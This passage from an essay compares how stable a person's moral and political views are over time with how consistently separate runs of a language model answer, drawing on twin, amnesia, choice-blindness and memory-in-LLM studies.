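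A person's settled views could themselves have arisen by chance. Kiley and Vaisey's model allows for updating before the study, and their respondents were all at least 18. On some questions, such as political views and whether people can be trusted, respondents aged 30 or under made lasting changes while older respondents showed no sign of them. We would expect this pattern if chance events in youth shaped opinions that later became stable, but also if young people were gradually finding the views that suited them. Reruns of a person's life from the age of 30 would probably agree on most of their general outlook for at least several years, but we can't tell from this evidence whether reruns from the age of 15 would.

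### Is carry-over part of having values?

So far we have treated carry-over as a contaminant that hides a person's real variability, but some philosophers would reject this. Michael Bratman argues that plans are useful partly because people don't reconsider them at every opportunity. Christine Korsgaard argues that people make themselves into unified agents by committing to principles. On views like these, part of holding a value is remembering what you decided and sticking to it.

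Suppose someone decides to stop eating meat, and a year later turns down a steak because of that decision. If we erased the decision from their memory, they might eat the steak. It would be strange to conclude that they never cared about animals, because we would have erased part of what their caring consisted of before testing it.

Commitments also often depend on other people and on physical surroundings. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in public behaviour, such as church attendance and party membership, were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who give them reasons to return. Switching political parties means changing a public registration, but people can change their ideology without telling anyone. These supports would keep a person's behaviour steady even if their private judgment of the same question varied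 from day to day.

The philosophers' reply shows that a value can be genuine even if it depends on memory, but not that the person would have adopted the same value in another run. A couple who met only because one of them missed a train may be truly and lastingly devoted to each other, but in most reruns of that day they would remain strangers. Similarly, someone may be firmly committed to a moral view that they could easily never have adopted. We need reruns from an earlier point to learn how likely a value was to arise, but not to learn how firm it is now.

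Not all carry-over is commitment. Someone who repeats last week's rating to avoid looking indecisive, or to finish the survey sooner, isn't expressing a value. Researchers could separate the two by telling people that the order of the options partly influenced their first answer. People who had come to endorse that answer might well keep it, while those who were only repeating themselves would have no reason to.

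The reply also affects the comparison with language models, because a fresh instance has had no chance to commit to anything during its run. If commitment is part of holding a value, comparing separate instances with one person's answers over time will make the person's values look more stable for reasons unrelated to how noisy each one's judgments of new cases are.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

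Carry-over, slow drift and settled points can all produce the same correlation between two sessions, but they make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the conditions:

| What researchers observe | If carry-over keeps answers stable | If outlooks drift slowly | If people return to a settled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation as the gap between sessions grows | Falls as carry-over fades, then levels off | Keeps falling for decades | Levels off quickly |
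| Consistency of people who forget their first answer | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Effect of an irrelevant push to the first answer | Shifts later answers too | Disappears | Disappears |

The push would be the most direct test because researchers can assign it at random. They could present a dilemma in two orders, one of which tends to raise ratings, and then give everyone the same version two weeks later. Suppose the order shifts first answers by half a point. If the noise has a correlation of 0.6 between sessions, and all of that correlation comes from carry-over, the groups should still differ by 0.3 points in the second session. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two more groups could read the two versions without answering. If the difference lasted only among people who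 had answered, then answering, and not just reading, would be responsible.

If carry-over reflects commitment, it should be stronger for answers people consider important, and stronger still for answers they have defended to others. If it only reflects memory, it should depend mainly on how well people remember what they said. People with amnesia offer a more extreme test, since they may not remember being asked.

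None of these experiments would show whether a person's values could have settled somewhere else. To test that, researchers need people who started out nearly alike and then lived separate lives, and identical twins are the closest available.

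## What happens when memory is taken from a person or given to a model?

Identical twins start with nearly the same genes, usually grow up in the same home, and then live separate adult lives. In 2005, Alford, Funk and Hibbing published a study of American twins' opinions on political topics such as school prayer and the death penalty. The overall scores of identical twins had a correlation of about 0.65.

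Some of the difference between twins must be occasion noise. If scores had a test-retest correlation of 0.85, the lasting part of the twins' scores would correlate at 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. About a quarter of the variance in lasting political outlook would then lie between twins who shared the same genes and childhood home.

Twins are a weak substitute for reruns, though. They know each other, so one may copy the other's politics or react against them, which reruns of one person couldn't do. They live through the same decades, usually in the same country, so they can't show what would have happened if their society had changed in a different way. Each pair also provides only two lives, which is enough to calculate an average over many pairs but not to find out whether a particular person could easily have turned out differently.

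Twins also split before birth, so they tell us little about how far reruns from the age of 15 or 30 would diverge. But Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that identical twins were no more alike in their politics than fraternal twins until about the age of 20. After leaving home, identical twins stayed similar while fraternal twins grew apart. This suggests that many young adults move towards views that suit them instead of keeping the ones they happened to hold at 15. But identical twins may also stay in closer contact as adults, which would produce the same pattern.

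### People who remember less

Twins each keep their own memories, so comparing them can't show how much memory contributes to the stability of a person's judgments. In 2010, Hourihan and Benjamin tested for the crowd-within effect, the gain in accuracy from averaging two guesses by the same person, in people with different memory spans (how much they could hold in mind at once). People with low spans gained more than people with high spans.

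The guesses of people with low spans must therefore have been further apart, which points towards more scattered answers when memory is weaker. But if the noise in two guesses has variance σ² and correlation *c*, the expected gain is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-c)}{2}$$

A gain of 50 from averaging two guesses could come from a variance of 100 and no correlation, or from a variance of 200 and a correlation of 0.5. People with low memory spans may therefore give more independent guesses, or their guesses may just be noisier. Hourihan and Benjamin favour independence, but their explanation concerns how people assemble the facts behind each guess, not whether they remember the first guess.

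Amnesia provides a more extreme test. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, studied 12 patients with severe difficulty forming new conscious memories and 12 people of similar age without amnesia. Everyone ranked 15 art prints by how much they liked them. They then chose which pair they would rather hang at home, the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th or those they had ranked 6th and 12th. Finally, they ranked all 15 again.

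Choosing a pair of prints seemed to make people like it more. The chosen prints rose relative to the rejected ones by an average of 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 places in the comparison group. Yet the patients did no better than chance when asked which prints they had chosen. They were right 44% of the time, compared with 91% for the comparison group. These percentages cover only prints that people correctly recognised from the choice, about 12 for all the patients together and 16 for the comparison group.

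If a forgotten choice can still change what people like, erasing someone's memory of an answer would not remove the answer's influence. Lazarsfeld's Mr Brown could forget every answer he gave, and his answers could still fail to be independent. The same possibility weakens the prediction that, if answers carry over, people who forget their first answer should be less consistent. They might stay consistent because the first answer changed their preferences before they forgot it.

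Noise could produce part of this result. Chen and Risen made this criticism of the whole method in 2010. Someone's first ranking may happen to put a print lower than they really like it. They are then more likely to choose that print than its rank suggests, and their next ranking will probably put it higher even if choosing had no effect. Lieberman and colleagues had everyone rank a second set of prints twice without choosing between them, and found no such shift. But this comparison can't rule out the noise explanation, because the shift it predicts arises only when a choice separates underrated prints from overrated ones.

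*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* reports the opposite result, that choices changed preferences only for items people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. This isn't decisive either, because people who have forgotten may guess that they chose whatever they now like better. Those guesses would look like correct memories whenever people's ratings had moved in the direction of their choice.

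Neither result shows whether forgetful people give inconsistent answers. The second set of prints could have helped, because the patients ranked it twice with little conscious memory of the first ranking. But Lieberman and colleagues report only average changes, in which rises and falls cancel out. The correlation between each patient's two rankings would have directly measured their consistency.

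### The same question every few minutes

Transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that usually passes within a day, comes closer to a natural rerun. According to *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, an episode lasts six to eight hours on average, and patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They can still reason and recall the distant past, as *Forgetting the Unforgettable* explains, but they repeatedly ask questions such as "What time is it?" and "How did I get here?"

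*An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* describes an early case from 1957. A 55-year-old schoolteacher from Brooklyn, Mr H., left his family for about 35 minutes during a visit to a department store and afterwards seemed bewildered. His daughter, a doctor, noticed that he kept asking the same questions. By the next day his memory was normal, except that he could not remember the hours of confusion.

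These descriptions suggest that patients who return to nearly the same state say nearly the same thing. But their situation strongly favours one response, since almost anyone who doesn't know where they are will ask. It is like a prompt for which a language model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. Families and doctors are also more likely to notice and write down a repeated question than a varied one, and these accounts don't include a count of how often patients asked something new.

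A close moral question would be more informative. If a doctor asked it every five minutes, a patient would give 24 answers in two hours, with little conscious memory of the previous ones. Such an experiment would be hard to justify, because the patients are often distressed and could not remember what they had agreed to.

### Giving people a false record of their answers

Researchers can also give people a false record of an answer instead of removing their memory of it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people walking through a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to combat crime and terrorism.

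The survey was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the first page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

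Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, including those they mentioned suspecting only afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one. Even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale, participants missed 31% of the reversals. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read what participants had said in defence of their views. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed on at least one argument that supported the opposite of the participant's original position.

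Participants accepted 53% of the reversals. If they had ignored the record and judged each statement again, they might have switched sides about 14% of the time, as people did with sacrificial dilemmas. If they relied on the record for some answers and judged the rest afresh, they would have relied on it about 45% of the time. This estimate is rough, because some participants may have gone along with the experimenter, who summarised each answer before asking for reasons.

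This supports the idea that an earlier answer can shape a later one, but it counts against exact memory as the explanation. People who fail to notice within minutes that someone has reversed their answer can't be relying on an exact memory of it, and they are even less likely to be deliberately repeating their original answer a week later.

### Do people keep the reversed view?

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the changes last. For their first experiment, they analysed data from 140 people from a Swedish university campus, who rated political statements on a tablet. Software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale, and participants accepted 52% of these changes. Participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.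 The table shows how often their new ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones. The last row combines the two above it.

| What happened to the original answer | Opposite side, minutes later | Opposite side, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Software left it alone | 11% | 12% |
| Software reversed it and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Software reversed it and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
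| All reversed answers | 43% | 26% |

The last row gives the fairest comparison with the untouched answers. The software chose at random which answers to reverse, but participants were more likely to accept a reversal when they had been less sure of their original answer. In this comparison, a false record still raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 14 percentage points after a week. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

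The untouched answers flipped about as often after minutes as after a week, at a rate close to the 14% for moral dilemmas.

This experiment is close to the test proposed earlier, in which researchers push a person's first answer and see whether later answers move with it. The software moved recorded answers by an average of about 48 points on a 100-point scale. A week later, participants' ratings of those statements had moved 4.6 points further in the false direction than their ratings of unaltered statements, about a tenth of the push. Accepted reversals had a larger effect, roughly 0.3 times the push, though the participants who accepted them may have been easier to influence.

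If these fractions also described carry-over for sacrificial dilemmas, we could use them as *c*, the correlation between the noise on two occasions. Given the observed correlation of 0.66, the correlation between reruns would be 0.62 if *c* were 0.1, or 0.51 if *c* were 0.3. On these figures, carry-over makes people look steadier than they are but doesn't account for most of their stability. But a genuine answer could affect later answers more than a false one does, and a week-long experiment can't measure commitments that people build up over years.

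Giving reasons increased the effect. Within minutes, participants who accepted a reversal and had to explain the false answer moved almost 10 points further than those who accepted one and only confirmed it. Defending a moral view in everyday life may strengthen it in the same way, even if the person first arrived at it by chance.

### Showing a model its earlier answer

Researchers can show a language model its earlier answer or hide it while keeping nearly everything else the same. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. They then asked for a final answer, either displaying the model's first answer or replacing it with "xx". In some conditions, they added advice that supposedly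 came from another model.

Without advice, the model changed about 12% of its first answers when the researchers hid them (calculated from the reported averages) and none when they showed them. With opposing advice, it changed 85% of hidden answers and 39% of shown ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when these were shown.

This experiment reproduces the effect at the center of the one-life argument. The model looked perfectly steady when it could see its first answer in the same conversation, but its answers in separate conversations would probably have differed on up to about one question in eight (12%). That figure is approximate because the second prompt differed slightly from the first, so it includes some effect of wording as well as sampling noise.

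In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different model. It then changed 33% of displayed answers and 31% of hidden ones, averaged over the different kinds of advice. Displaying the answer therefore had a stabilising effect only when it was presented as the model's own.

In another test, the model had the easy task of saying which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time but changed its genuine answers only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the recorded answer. Similarly, people in the moral survey were more likely to notice a reversal when they had expressed a strong opinion. But all the model's questions had correct answers, so these results don't establish that a model would stick to a first moral verdict as firmly.

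### Does memory push separate runs apart?

An urn example from probability theory shows how memory can make each run steadier while leaving different runs just as likely to disagree. The urn starts with one white ball for "yes" and one black ball for "no". Each answer comes from drawing a ball at random, which is then returned with another ball of the same colour, making the same answer more likely next time.

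If we never added balls, any two answers would disagree half the time, whether they came from the same run or different runs. When we add them, two answers from the same run disagree only a third of the time, but answers from different runs still disagree half the time. The share of "yes" also varies more from run to run. After 100 answers, it would usually be between 40% and 60% without memory, but with memory every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

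With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the total variance is 0.25 with or without memory. Without memory, all of it is within runs. With memory, 0.167 is within runs and 0.083 is between the runs' long-run averages, so memory shifts a third of the variance from within runs to between them. Gemma's displayed answers are the extreme case, in which all the variance is between runs.

Memory can have the opposite effect if every run receives the same information. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), describes how stored goals can keep agents from drifting from their objectives. Starting every agent with the same stored goals should make separate runs more alike, but a record of each run's own answers could make them differ more.

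A fixed description can also provide much of the stability that developers hope to get from memory. In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models play older people, relatives and care workers with assigned personalities. Test-retest reliability was between 0.85 and 0.96 in all four versions of the system, including the one that had only a prompt. With long-term memory added, the researchers could tell the roles apart with 89% accuracy, up from 83%. Adding a structured account of each character's beliefs and habits increased a measure of internal consistency from 0.70 to 0.89. The researchers credit this account and further training, but not memory, with reducing drift. As with any test-retest correlation, the reliability was high partly because the characters differed from one another.

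*Layered Mutability* (2026) also found that a short description could matter more than a long memory. Changing two sentences in a model's description of itself changed the wording of its responses by 0.77 for GPT-4o mini and 0.73 for Claude Haiku 4.5, on a measure of how much text differs. Adding a 50-item memory raised these figures only to 0.83 and 0.75, but the first change was so large that it left little room for memory to add more. The measure compares wording, and differently worded answers can express the same values.

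Different experiences can still make runs differ. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality scores varied very little when researchers repeated the test under neutral conditions. It also measured how the scores changed after placing the models in different locations or life events. Two agents that start with the same description could therefore diverge as they accumulate different experiences, even if sampling noise has little effect on their test scores.

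Groups of agents with memory can develop in similar ways each time an experiment is run. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers let 50 such agents interact freely, without a set goal, and ran the experiment ten times. In every run, the agents mixed widely at first, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Each agent's partner and values could still have differed from run to run.

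The researchers also exchanged memories between agents, which nobody can do with people. One agent with an authoritarian persona had very different personality scores from the others. When the researchers gave it an ordinary agent's memories but kept its persona, its scores fell between its own earlier scores and those of ordinary agents. Giving its memories to an ordinary agent had a similar result, so both persona and memories affected the agents' scores.
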